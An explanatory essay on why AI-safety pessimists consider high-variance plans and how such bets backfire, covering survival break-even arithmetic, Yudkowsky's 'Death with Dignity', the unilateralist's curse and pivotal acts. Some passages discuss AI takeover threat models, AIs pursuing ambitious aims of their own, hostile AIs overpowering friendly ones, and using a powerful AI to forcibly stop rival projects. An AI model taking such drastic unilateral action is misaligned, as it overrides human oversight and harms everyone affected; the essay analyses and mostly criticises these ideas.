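# High-Variance Bets by AI Safety Pessimists and How They Can Backfire

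## Why people who expect failure consider risky plans

In AI safety debates, a high-variance bet is a plan with a wide range of possible results, including a small chance of a very good one and a real chance of harm. Some people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe argue that such plans deserve support because ordinary safety work will fail. Their proposals include funding obscure mathematics, raising human intelligence by genetic means, and using the first trustworthy AI to stop every rival project (a "pivotal act"). Many of the sharpest objections to these plans come from people who also expect catastrophe.

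### The pessimist's position

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field. "Pessimist" is used here as a neutral term for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely unless the present course changes.

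The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, regards human extinction as the default outcome if governments do not halt AI development. Its research leaders put the chance above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* attributes the danger partly to how AI systems are made. Training automatically produces an enormous neural network, without anyone writing its rules by hand, and developers can inspect what goes in much more easily than they can explain what happens inside. Pessimists add that developers who built a system far more capable than themselves, with aims they did not choose, would probably have no chance to correct the mistake.

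Few others go as high as 90%, and in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd writes that the figure puts MIRI at odds with almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the risk. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026), which reports a mean of 50.5% for the self-selected audience at its own event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates secondhand: above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, 50% for the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, 20% for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and below 0.01% for his colleague Yann LeCun. These people do not all mean the same thing by catastrophe, so the comparison is rough, but the spread matters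 because whether a risky plan makes sense depends heavily on the baseline survival probability, the chance that humanity survives if nobody makes the bet.

### Why a losing side wants variance

The underlying idea is familiar from sport. Skinner and Goldman (2015) point out in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* that a team wins if it outscores its opponent, whatever the margin. Losing by one point is as bad as losing by forty, so a team that is far behind should care much more about its chance of winning than about its average point difference.

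Over many plays the final difference roughly follows a bell curve. Two numbers describe the curve: the expected margin μ, and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely results scatter around that margin. The chance of winning is the share of the curve that lies above zero. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, shows that this share depends only on the ratio Z = μ/σ:

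P(win) = ½ [1 + erf(Z/√2)]

Here erf is the Gaussian error function, which simply rises as Z rises.

Suppose a team expects to lose by 10 points, and its margin is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. A tie is two standard deviations above its expected result, so it wins 2.3% of the time. If it switches to a riskier style of play that keeps the expected margin at −10 but doubles the standard deviation to 10, its chance of winning rises to 15.9%. For a team that expects to win by 10, the same switch lowers the chance of winning from 97.7% to 84.1%.

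An underdog can benefit from higher variance even when it lowers the expected margin. If the wilder style made the team expect to lose by five more points, or 15 in total, it would still win 6.7% of the time, nearly three times as often as with its original style. The advantage disappears only when the expected loss reaches 20 points. Skinner works through a case from basketball in which a team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots. Shooting only three-pointers lowers its expected score by 10% and raises the variance (σ²) of that score by 90%. Against an opponent who makes 55% of its two-pointers, he finds that the switch improves the team's chance of winning, despite increasing its average margin of defeat, once it trails by more than about 0.39 points for each possession left, or roughly eight points with twenty possessions to go.

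To a convinced pessimist, humanity looks like a basketball team that is 10 points down. If extinction is coming regardless, a failed plan appears to make nothing worse, and a plan with a 2% chance of working appears to raise the chance of survival from zero to 2%. But the team can see the score, while a pessimist can only estimate the chance of extinction. If that estimate is wrong, a drastic plan does its damage in a world that could have survived without it.

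### A break-even point for survival

A simple model makes the trade visible. It is an illustration original to this text, and its numbers measure nothing real. Let p be the baseline survival probability. Suppose that a bet would rescue an otherwise lost world with chance g, and would ruin an otherwise safe world with chance h. If somebody makes the bet, humanity survives with probability p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g. Subtracting p gives the change that the bet brings about:

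(1 − p)g − ph

The bet pays only if this quantity is positive, which is the case when p is below g/(g + h).

A plan might have a 2% chance of saving a world that would otherwise be lost and a 30% chance of ruining one that would otherwise be safe. It would improve the overall odds only if the chance of a safe outcome without it were below 0.02/0.32, or 6.25%.

| Baseline survival | Survival after the bet | Change in percentage points |
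|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | +1.7 |
| 5% | 5.4% | +0.4 |
| 10% | 8.8% | −1.2 |
| 50% | 36.0% | −14.0 |
| 95% | 66.6% | −28.4 |

Someone who puts humanity's chance of survival at 5% accepts this bet, while someone who puts it at 10% refuses, even though both expect doom and agree on every fact about the plan. Both estimates fit MIRI's "upward of 90%" chance of doom. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put survival at about 95%, and by that estimate the same bet would reduce humanity's chance of survival by more than a quarter.

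Overestimating the plan's chance of success can also make a bad bet look good. If the true chance of rescue is 1% rather than 2%, the threshold drops to 3.2%, and the person at 5% who took the bet has made things worse by about half a percentage point.

The model leaves out several things, including error in p. Because the change in survival is linear in p, a person who is unsure of p should use the average of the values she thinks possible, weighted by their probability. Suppose a pessimist is 90% confident that the baseline is 1%, but allows a 10% chance that her critics are right and it is 60%. Her average is 6.9%, which is above the threshold, so even this fairly small doubt means she should refuse a bet she would accept if she were sure of the 1%.

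Estimates of p may be unreliable. *Playing in the dark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the problem to poker, where luck obscures skill until the players have played about a hundred thousand hands, and notes that humanity gets to play only one. It concludes that nobody can tell from current events whether things are going well or badly, so people should back a diverse portfolio of bets, including some that sound wrong. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion fits cheap research much better than it fits drastic action, because an investor whose venture fails loses only the stake, while a bet with a large h can lose what belongs to everyone else.

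Forecasts of smaller disasters do not give the probability that humanity survives either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert forecast of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Humanity could suffer such an event and still be very likely to survive. The event might even improve its chances, if the shock moved governments to act.

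The model also treats the bet as the last move in the game. Real bets change what people can do afterwards. In September 2021, in the chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a participant asked about stirring up enough public fear to make all AI projects difficult. Yudkowsky replied that this might buy somewhere between three months and two years, at a tremendous cost in goodwill, and that it might leave the public too frightened to allow the one project that could make use of a breakthrough. A plan like that can look acceptable on the day and still be a mistake, because it uses up an option that somebody would have needed later. By the same reasoning it is often worth waiting to learn more about p before betting. (The pessimist's answer is that there may be no time to wait, and if she is right about that, the answer is a good one.)

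Finally, some outcomes may be worse than extinction. A trailing basketball team can afford to take risks because no result is worse than a loss, but a failed attempt to control advanced AI could end in permanent tyranny or suffering on a vast scale. If the bet above also carried a 1% chance of an outcome as much worse than extinction as survival is better, that would cancel half of the 2% gain, even for someone certain that humanity would otherwise go extinct.

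### "Death with Dignity"

The best-known advice on how to act under such odds comes from Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, and it mostly warns against desperate bets. He posted it on the forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022, under a title announcing that MIRI had adopted a new "Death with Dignity" strategy. He chose the date deliberately, and the post ends by playing with the question of whether it is a joke. But he had already used the phrase in earnest in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, where he told the participants that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that preparing for an unknown miracle probably looks like trying to die with more dignity.

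The post starts from the claim that humanity will not solve alignment, or even try very hard. When the chance of survival is tiny, a project that doubles it takes it, in his phrase, "from 0% to 0%", and few people will be motivated to devote their careers to that. So he proposes a different measure, which he calls dignity and defines as humanity's log odds of survival.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, log odds are measured in bits, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising a probability from 0.1% to 0.2% adds almost exactly one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. Plotted against effort, the probability of success follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom, so effort there seems to achieve nothing, but the curve becomes a straight line when success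 is measured in log odds.

Log odds rise exactly when probability rises, so changing the unit cannot turn a bad plan into a good one. The bet in the table, for example, adds about 0.12 bits for the person at 5% and removes about 0.2 bits for the person at 10%. The change does affect a person's sense of scale, in both directions. Someone who thinks in percentages may feel there is nothing left to lose when the chance of success is one in a thousand, but a blunder that halves that chance lowers the log odds by a full bit.

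Yudkowsky then addresses the argument for desperate schemes in a series of questions and answers. An imaginary reader has a clever plan to save the world. There are strong reasons to think it cannot work, but if those reasons are correct, everyone dies anyway, so the reader asks whether to act as if they were wrong. In a more technical version, the reader argues that all the value lies in the possible worlds where the plan works, so only those worlds are worth planning for.

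He answers that this misunderstands how humanity might survive. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because some part of the pessimistic view proved wrong in a helpful way, at a point nobody had predicted, and because some people were able to take advantage of it. They would have the resources and presence of mind to do so only if they had spent the preceding years facing the situation as it was, so people who had staked everything on one particular miracle would be poorly prepared to use a different one.

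Convenient assumptions also accumulate. A person who responds to an unwelcome fact by saying "if that is true we are doomed, so I may as well assume it is false" will say the same about the next one. If each assumption has a one in five chance of being right and they are independent, then after five of them the person is planning for a world that has about a 0.03% chance of being real. Yudkowsky thinks an argument of this form could justify at most one such assumption, ever, and that people who reason this way rarely keep count.

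He also argues that plans in an untested field do worse than they look on paper, so if one seems at first to have a 40% chance of working, he puts its real chance at zero. He expects most desperate schemes to do active harm, because a person who answers every criticism with "well, otherwise we're all doomed" has disabled the process that would have caught the plan's faults. At the very least, such schemes take money and talent away from more realistic work.

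Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to lying and to breaking ordinary moral rules. He thinks that robbing a bank to give the money to the poor has bad consequences overall, so the case against it does not depend on a rule against theft, as some people assume. A society in which people rob banks for good causes cannot store money safely, and the robberies give the cause a bad name. Likewise, supporters who discover that a movement lied to them about its prospects will not believe it when it has something true and urgent to tell them. He adds that a plan which will not save the world anyway is an especially poor reason to give up his ethics.

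Less of Yudkowsky's argument follows from the break-even model than one might expect. When p is very small, the harm term ph is very small too. At a baseline of 0.1%, a plan with a 30% chance of ruining a safe world still improves the overall odds if its chance of rescuing a lost one is above 0.03%. The more pessimistic one is, the more easily a reckless plan passes this test, so Yudkowsky cannot rely on the harm alone. He also needs the real chance of rescue to be below that threshold, and for this he relies on his steep discount on clever ideas. He supports the discount by comparison with rocketry and computer security, where first attempts tend to fail in ways their designers did not foresee. The comparison is reasonable, but it is a judgement from experience about a certain type of plan and planner, and it does not prove that a pessimist is wrong to believe her own plan is of a different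 type.

### Playing to your outs

Not everyone who agreed with Yudkowsky's advice liked his slogan, "dying with dignity." It reminded Ladish of a terminal patient who has stopped fighting. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrows a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering* to describe what he considers a better attitude for people who accept that the odds are terrible but want to keep fighting. An "out" is a card that would still win a losing hand. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage, works out which cards could save her, and plays as if she will draw one. Ladish believes this is the same underlying strategy as Yudkowsky's, approached in a different frame of mind.

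The card player's maxim is a simple form of the variance argument, and Ladish warns readers not to take it as a reason to stake everything on an unlikely scheme. He says playing to outs may mostly mean looking for them, for instance by searching for new alignment strategies or for policies that would give researchers more time. He does accept one kind of long shot. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them while doubting that the others will happen. He distinguishes this from assuming that something improbable is true because it is convenient. The distinction seems sound, because someone working on a necessary part does not have to believe anything false. He calls most crazy or violent plans really dumb and unlikely to work.

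Several commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* were not reassured. The main objection was that a *Magic* player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's options. Someone who thinks she is playing to her outs may be playing only to the ones she has thought of, and may be ruining others she never noticed. The commenter who raised this pointed out that she can make this mistake just by not asking whether anyone on Earth has found, or will find, an approach she missed, even if she never explicitly believes that no one has or will. Another commenter observed that one out might be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case nearly any gamble is worse than ordinary sensible play.

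In the model, these replies are about the product ph. The unnoticed outs make up much of p, and h measures their destruction, so a person who cannot see them will underestimate both p and h and find the bet more attractive than it is.

Another concern was how many people might follow the slogan. One commenter expected that a hundred readers acting on it without common leadership would work at cross-purposes. Another noted that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a message that steers most readers well can still do harm if a very few take it as permission. Ladish accepted this as a legitimate concern but replied that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example offers little reassurance, because the cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed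 more than a dozen people. His stronger point was that discouraging people also does harm. A leading alignment researcher had told him that constantly hearing how every plan would fail was demotivating, and a field in which nobody proposes plans will not find an out.

People have since applied the expression to plans much larger than a research project. Herd uses it for MIRI's campaign to shut down AGI research altogether. He says MIRI expects this strategy to fail but prefers it because MIRI considers everything else more hopeless.

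### Success without dignity

This reasoning assumes that the baseline chance of success is very low. Karnofsky disputes that in a 2023 essay on success without dignity. He thinks humanity would have a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the communities working on AI risk stopped growing, gained no further influence and had no surprising insights.

He imagines it happening in two stages. Developers first build AI systems of roughly human ability, which might be easy to align, though he grants that they might also be extremely hard to align. Fairly simple precautions could help, such as training some AIs to make the best case that other AIs are dangerous, or running hostile tests on a system to expose its faults. Companies might do much of this for commercial reasons, if only to avoid lawsuits. In the second stage, large numbers of reasonably safe AIs would help keep more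 dangerous systems from getting loose. They might find a cheap alignment method that also works on stronger systems, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict controls.

Karnofsky calls his own sketch vague and says critics will easily find holes in it. He lists three reasons it might fail: AI could pass human level too quickly for the first stage to happen, even human-level systems might have ambitious aims of their own, and a small number of hostile AIs might be able to defeat a large number of friendly ones. He rates each of these below 50%. If the three dangers were independent and each had a 40% chance of occurring, the chance of escaping them all would be only about one in five. He also drew some hope from how little the leading models of the time had been trained by rewarding results regardless of how the system reached them, but he guessed that this would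 change for the worse. Developers have since moved toward more of this training.

Karnofsky's conclusion survives these doubts because even a 10% baseline, his figure for a world that makes almost no further effort, is above the threshold in the example. At the 50% that *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes to him, the same bet would lower humanity's chances by 14 percentage points. He also observes that people who think nothing short of a miracle can help tend to value only buying time and finding geniuses. If the outcome is open, many ordinary things improve the odds, including clear communication and a good reputation with regulators and the public. He suspects that the miracle view appeals to some people because it excuses them from this work. Whether or not he is right about that, a failed gamble would damage ordinary assets such as reputation.

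### How a bet can backfire

A bet backfires when it leaves the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. This can happen in four ways. One mistaken group can decide for everyone by carrying out a plan that all the others considered and rejected. A plan can speed up the race to build AGI, as Yudkowsky feared in the 2021 chat when he imagined officials treating public alarm about AI as a reason to get there first. It can damage pessimists' credibility, so that the people who most need to hear a warning associate it with cranks or liars. And it can make coordination harder, since governments and companies that have been threatened or tricked have less reason to trust the next proposal for mutual restraint.

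## The unilateralist's curse and how it applies to pessimists

The unilateralist's curse is the danger that one mistaken group will decide for everyone. Three Oxford researchers, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, set out a small mathematical theory of it in a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), and published a revised version as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They argue that when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, and each acts on her own judgement, someone will take it more often than is best, even if they all want only the common good.

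One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who in 1859 imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and might provide some hunting. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the curse works

Suppose N agents are each deciding whether to carry out some act. The act has a true value V*, which is positive if it would make the world better and negative if it would make it worse. Each agent's estimate of V* is the true value plus a random error, independent of the other agents' errors. An agent goes ahead if her estimate is above zero, and the act happens if even one agent goes ahead.

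Take a harmful act with V* = −1, and let the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An agent mistakes the act for a good one if her error is greater than +1. If F(x) is the chance that an error falls below x, the probability of that mistake is

p = 1 − F(−V*) = 1 − F(1) = 15.9%

The world avoids the act only if all N agents judge it correctly, so the probability that it happens is

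P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A single agent does the harmful thing 15.9% of the time. With four agents the figure is almost exactly 50%, with five it is 57.8%, and with ten it is 82.2%. The agents are not selfish or biased, and each is as likely to underrate the act as to overrate it. But the underestimates have no effect, because the act happens if even one agent's estimate is positive. The average of ten estimates will usually be close to −1, but the highest is typically around +0.5. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins it and pays too much.

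Good acts still almost always get done. If V* is +1, at least one of five agents will carry out the act more than 99.9% of the time. The curse is most serious when nobody can undo the act, but reversible mistakes also waste effort and can lead people who disagree to keep doing and undoing the same thing.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one agent can block a good act. If V* is +1 and all five agents must consent, each has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking the act harmful, and at least one blocks it 57.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the examples of a treaty that every signatory must ratify and the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Armstrong (2012) observes in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that under a unanimity rule, the agent with the lowest opinion of a policy decides whether it goes ahead.

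### What the remedies demand

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which a person in this position should make herself less likely to act or block alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The obvious remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for the agents to talk to each other. If they share their evidence and reasoning, they may come to agree, and even if they only average their estimates, most of the errors cancel. But they have to know who the others are and have time to consult them. Sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the information at all. Scientists who had accidentally made an airborne strain of HIV, for example, could not ask the whole world whether to publish the discovery without revealing it. And people often still disagree after they have heard all of each other's evidence and reasoning.

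An agent who cannot talk to the others can still ask what true value her estimate would imply if it were the highest in the group. She should plan for that case because her choice matters only when everyone else has held back. Sensible bidders make a similar correction when they offer less than they think an object is worth. Bostrom and colleagues work through a version in which the true values of possible acts vary as widely as the agents' errors. Each agent should then act only if her estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above about 1 when there are four. With four agents and a true value of −1, this higher threshold cuts the chance of the harmful act from 50% to about 9%. At a true value of +1, somebody still acts about 94% of the time. But to use the method, each agent needs a fair idea of how many others could act, how error-prone they are, and whether they are making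 the same correction. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually manage this.

The third remedy, "comply in action, defy in thought," changes people's conduct but not their opinions. An agent can defer to an existing law or custom, or to a vote among everyone who could act. If a vote is impossible, she can go ahead only if she expects that she would win one. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's bias, though it wouldn't correct that person's own mistakes. American microbiologists did better in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA. The suspension held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for resuming the research.

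The table works out some of these rules for five agents with the same errors as before.

| Who decides | Harmful act (V* = −1) happens | Good act (V* = +1) happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| The tallest agent | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| A majority of the five | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| The average of all five estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |

Voting does nearly as well as full sharing, but someone has to decide who votes. A vote among those able to act excludes anyone who gave up that ability because they thought the act was wrong, which biases the result towards acting. A vote among everyone affected avoids this problem but includes people who may lack the relevant knowledge. Deferring to national law is also flawed, because the country that permits an act is likely to be the one that views it most favorably.

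### Agents who reason about their own position

A LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, takes the second remedy further and argues that only agents who reason naively suffer the full curse. In its example, the HIV discovery, any one of the scientists can publish, and publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose each scientist's private impression is right 75% of the time.

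Suppose each scientist publishes whenever her own impression is favourable. A scientist with a favourable impression realises that her choice matters only if all the others stay silent, which under this rule means that their impressions were unfavourable. With five scientists, that would be one favourable impression against four unfavourable ones, and the chance that publication is good would be about 3.6%. She therefore stays silent, even though she hasn't communicated with the others.

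But if everyone reasons this way and nobody ever publishes, she learns nothing from the others' silence and should trust her own impression. In one stable solution, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a small probability, chosen so that, given the others' silence, she is indifferent between publishing and not publishing. For a group of fifteen, this probability is about 15%.

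Fifteen naive scientists would publish a harmful finding 98.7% of the time. Fifteen rational ones would publish it about 43% of the time, and would fail to publish a beneficial finding about 18% of the time. Adding more rational scientists barely changes these two figures. Rational agents do much better than naive ones but are, in the post's words, "still rather lousy". A majority vote among the fifteen would go wrong less than 2% of the time, so consulting others works much better than reasoning alone, however cleverly.

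To get even this far, the scientists must also know how many of them could publish and how reliable their impressions are. They must have the same goals, expect everyone else to do the same calculation, and be willing to leave a grave decision to a lottery. Their errors must be independent, and one commenter warned that the result no longer holds if they are not. Armstrong had already shown that a single agent can abandon such a lottery without changing the expected outcome, as long as everyone else sticks to it. So no individual has much reason to keep to it, and if several drop it and publish on every favourable impression, the group moves back towards the naive result.

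As evidence that people can reason like this, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites experiments in which individual jurors adjusted their votes to a unanimity rule, and a study of federal auctions in which firms bid with impressive rationality. But firms that bid often can learn from their losses, while someone deciding whether to take a drastic step to prevent an AI catastrophe has no chance to practice first.

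### Institutions and dissenters

Armstrong's published reply, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), accepts the theory but argues that society already manages the problem in many settings. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because a long series of later tests is designed to catch the dangers. Most cities could probably afford to cool the planet by putting sulphates into the stratosphere, yet it is hard to imagine one doing so over the objections of the rest of the world. International negotiation would get in the way and force the parties to share what they know.

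Armstrong expects the curse to matter where such protections are missing. He lists small risks of enormous harm, weakly regulated fields (his example is leaded petrol in the 1920s), and new technologies that the rules have not caught up with. He says future AI fits all three descriptions. His reply is therefore less reassuring about high-variance bets on AI than about most other cases.

A different objection is that conformity can silence a minority that is right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, also on LessWrong, gives the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. The post argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the loss of funding or liberty, and that one more principle of conformity would mostly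 slow progress. It argues that critics of a dangerous plan should point to the specific harm.

Bostrom and colleagues had raised much of this against themselves. In 2013 they called it "embarrassing" that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The 2016 version omits that passage but keeps the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember lone successes better than lone failures, and that a wider electorate might have approved of the leak. They also concede that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. This concession is substantial because removing the curse could make things worse in a group that still defers too much.

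The objection is strongest for ideas and weakest for irreversible acts. Other doctors could test Semmelweis's claim, and if he had been wrong, they would have lost little by washing their hands. But if a bet ruins a world that would otherwise have survived, nobody can try again. One commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* made the related point that if the machine gun's inventor had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some inventions now could decide humanity's fate for good. Another suggested that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally." That answers most of the worry about silencing dissenters, since a pessimist can argue for an unpopular plan without carrying it out. It does not help a whistle-blower like Ellsberg, whose unilateral act was to disclose information.

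### The most pessimistic actor decides

The following example is original to this report. The bet from the previous section improves humanity's chances of survival only if the baseline probability is below 6.25%. Suppose the baseline is 20%, so that the bet would lower those chances by 4.4 percentage points. People's estimates of the baseline scatter around the truth. Suppose their standard deviation is 1.5 bits in log odds, so that a typical error makes the odds of survival look almost three times better or worse than they are. About one person in ten will then put the baseline below 6.25% and conclude that the bet is worth making.

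If only one actor can make the bet, the chance that she favours it is 10%. If ten can, and they err independently, the chance that at least one favours it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The most pessimistic capable actor decides for everyone. (If the true baseline were 2%, her willingness to act would help, just as the curse does little harm to good acts.)

Real estimates vary far more than this. In September 2026, the research group AI Impacts published a survey of AI researchers, with answers from December 2024. The median estimate for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency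 Ethereum, a difference of about 13 bits. Only Yampolskiy's and Yudkowsky's figures there clearly pass the test for this bet, and Yudkowsky opposes desperate schemes for other reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess," according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

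An actor who puts the chance of survival at 5% could correct for being more pessimistic than others. If hers is the lowest of ten equally reliable estimates and she has no other evidence, it is probably too low by about 2.3 bits. Correcting for this raises her estimate to roughly 21%, and she should then refuse the bet.

A convinced pessimist will say that the estimates are not equally reliable, because most of the others have never studied the arguments. There is some support for this. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, so the pessimist's extreme estimate may reflect knowledge that they lack. But people who find the arguments convincing are also more likely to keep reading them, so the best-read group would be gloomier than average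 even if the arguments were wrong. The self-selected audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was far gloomier than AI researchers, though even its average estimate would not justify taking the bet.

The number of people able to act differs greatly between bets. Only a few organisations could hope to build the first superintelligence, while almost anyone could attack an AI executive. Conversely, if a halt to AI development required every capable country to take part, the country least worried about AI could prevent it.

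The 65% figure also depends on the ten actors making independent errors, which is unlikely for people who read the same essays and talk to one another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes experts as falling into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. If the ten actors belong to two circles of five, and everyone in a circle reaches the same estimate, the chance that anyone favours the bad bet drops to 19%. If all ten reach the same estimate, it is 10%, the same as for one person.

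Shared reading therefore makes a lone dissenter less likely, but it also makes the remedies less effective. If the ten actors' errors are independent, a majority would approve the bad bet about once in 7,000 cases. If all ten think alike, they unanimously approve it one time in ten, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation. Milder correlation does less damage, and Bostrom and colleagues note that majority voting can tolerate some of it. But if the texts everyone has read are too gloomy, each actor's chance of favouring the bet rises above 10%, and comparing notes within the group will not reveal the mistake.

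A pessimist who wants a check on her plan should therefore ask people outside her circle and pay special attention to anyone who shares her pessimism but still rejects the plan. An optimist may reject it only because she thinks humanity will probably survive. Someone who also puts survival at 5% must think the plan is less likely to work, or more likely to do harm, than its supporter does, so her rejection is evidence about the plan itself.

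## Pivotal acts: using the first aligned AI to stop all others

Most people in AI safety now use "pivotal act" to mean one group deliberately deciding for everyone by using the first aligned AI to stop all rival projects. Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that humanity needs such an act.

### Two meanings of the term

The original definition comes from *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about alignment. It covers a broad range of actions, but only those that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". An existential catastrophe is the opposite, because it makes a large negative difference on the same timescale.

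The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces. A red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. Changing the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game would go on much as before. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either. An AI that copied fifty researchers into software and ran them at 10,000 times normal speed would count as pivotal, even though the researchers might still fail to solve alignment.

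Arbital calls this a "guarded" definition, meaning one that people should resist stretching. Its example is a researcher who takes money meant for preventing extinction and writes about unemployment among truck drivers. She can always argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Almost anything can be linked to survival this way, so the definition is strict in order to exclude such indirect links.

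Arbital's definition of a pivotal act doesn't mention attacking rivals. Its list of possible pivotal acts includes preventing hostile superintelligences, but also large improvements in human intelligence. According to a LessWrong post, *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Arbital published its definition in 2015, the term began to circulate around 2020, and it spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. Most people seem to have picked up the term from context rather than from Arbital. Many came to use it for forcibly shutting down every other AGI project, while others stretched it to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years.

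As a result, people often misunderstand each other. Someone who says that humanity needs a pivotal act may mean only that small improvements will not add up to safety, but listeners may think she is calling for sabotage. Someone who objects to sabotage may seem to deny that the world needs any large change. The original definition also counts only actions that turn out well, which obscures the most important danger here, that an attempt at a pivotal act can backfire. The rest of this section uses the common, narrower meaning.

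### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky set out his case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. The argument for a pivotal act is spread over several entries and comes to five steps:

1. Other developers will soon be able to build a lethal system. The necessary chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to.
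2. Restraint by the leading developers only postpones this. Weaker and weaker groups become able to do the same, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole world.
3. Building a weak, safe AI does not solve the problem, because it leaves everyone else free to build a strong one.
4. No act within human reach prevents them. The people who would resist are about as capable as the people who want to stop them.
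5. So while only one group or a few have AGI, someone must use an aligned AGI to do something strong enough to prevent the others from destroying the world.

Many people have hoped to avoid the last step by finding what Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal weak act". The AI would be too weak to be dangerous, whatever its aims, yet strong enough to prevent every other AGI by doing something people could not do without it. Yudkowsky says that no such act exists and that there is no reason to expect one. For example, he thinks an AI that improved public debate by posting well-informed arguments on Twitter would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

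The argument depends mostly on its second and fourth steps, which are largely judgements about politics. If governments could enforce a worldwide halt, the conclusion would not follow, and the second step allows for that exception.

The argument also assumes that safety requires stopping the other projects, but withstanding them might be enough. A commenter on one of the critiques discussed below asked why the first safe AI could not help people defend themselves, for instance by producing vaccines against engineered viruses, deterring attackers, or helping rivals reach agreements. A safe project with a head start might also grow faster than its competitors. But the same commenter admitted that this idea has a serious weakness, because caution takes time and money, so less careful projects might overtake the safe one.

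The fifth step is most plausible if AI improves so suddenly that one developer gets far ahead of everyone else. If several companies reach similar abilities within weeks of each other, none of them can stop the rest without a fight, and by then less powerful AIs may already have changed what governments can detect and enforce.

### "Burn all GPUs" as a stand-in

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the specialised chips that developers use to train AI. Others often quote it as "melt all GPUs". In *AGI Ruin* he says that he does not advocate this and that nobody should want to use a powerful AGI for it. To find every chip in the world, the AI would have to operate in a very complicated environment, which would make it needlessly hard to align.

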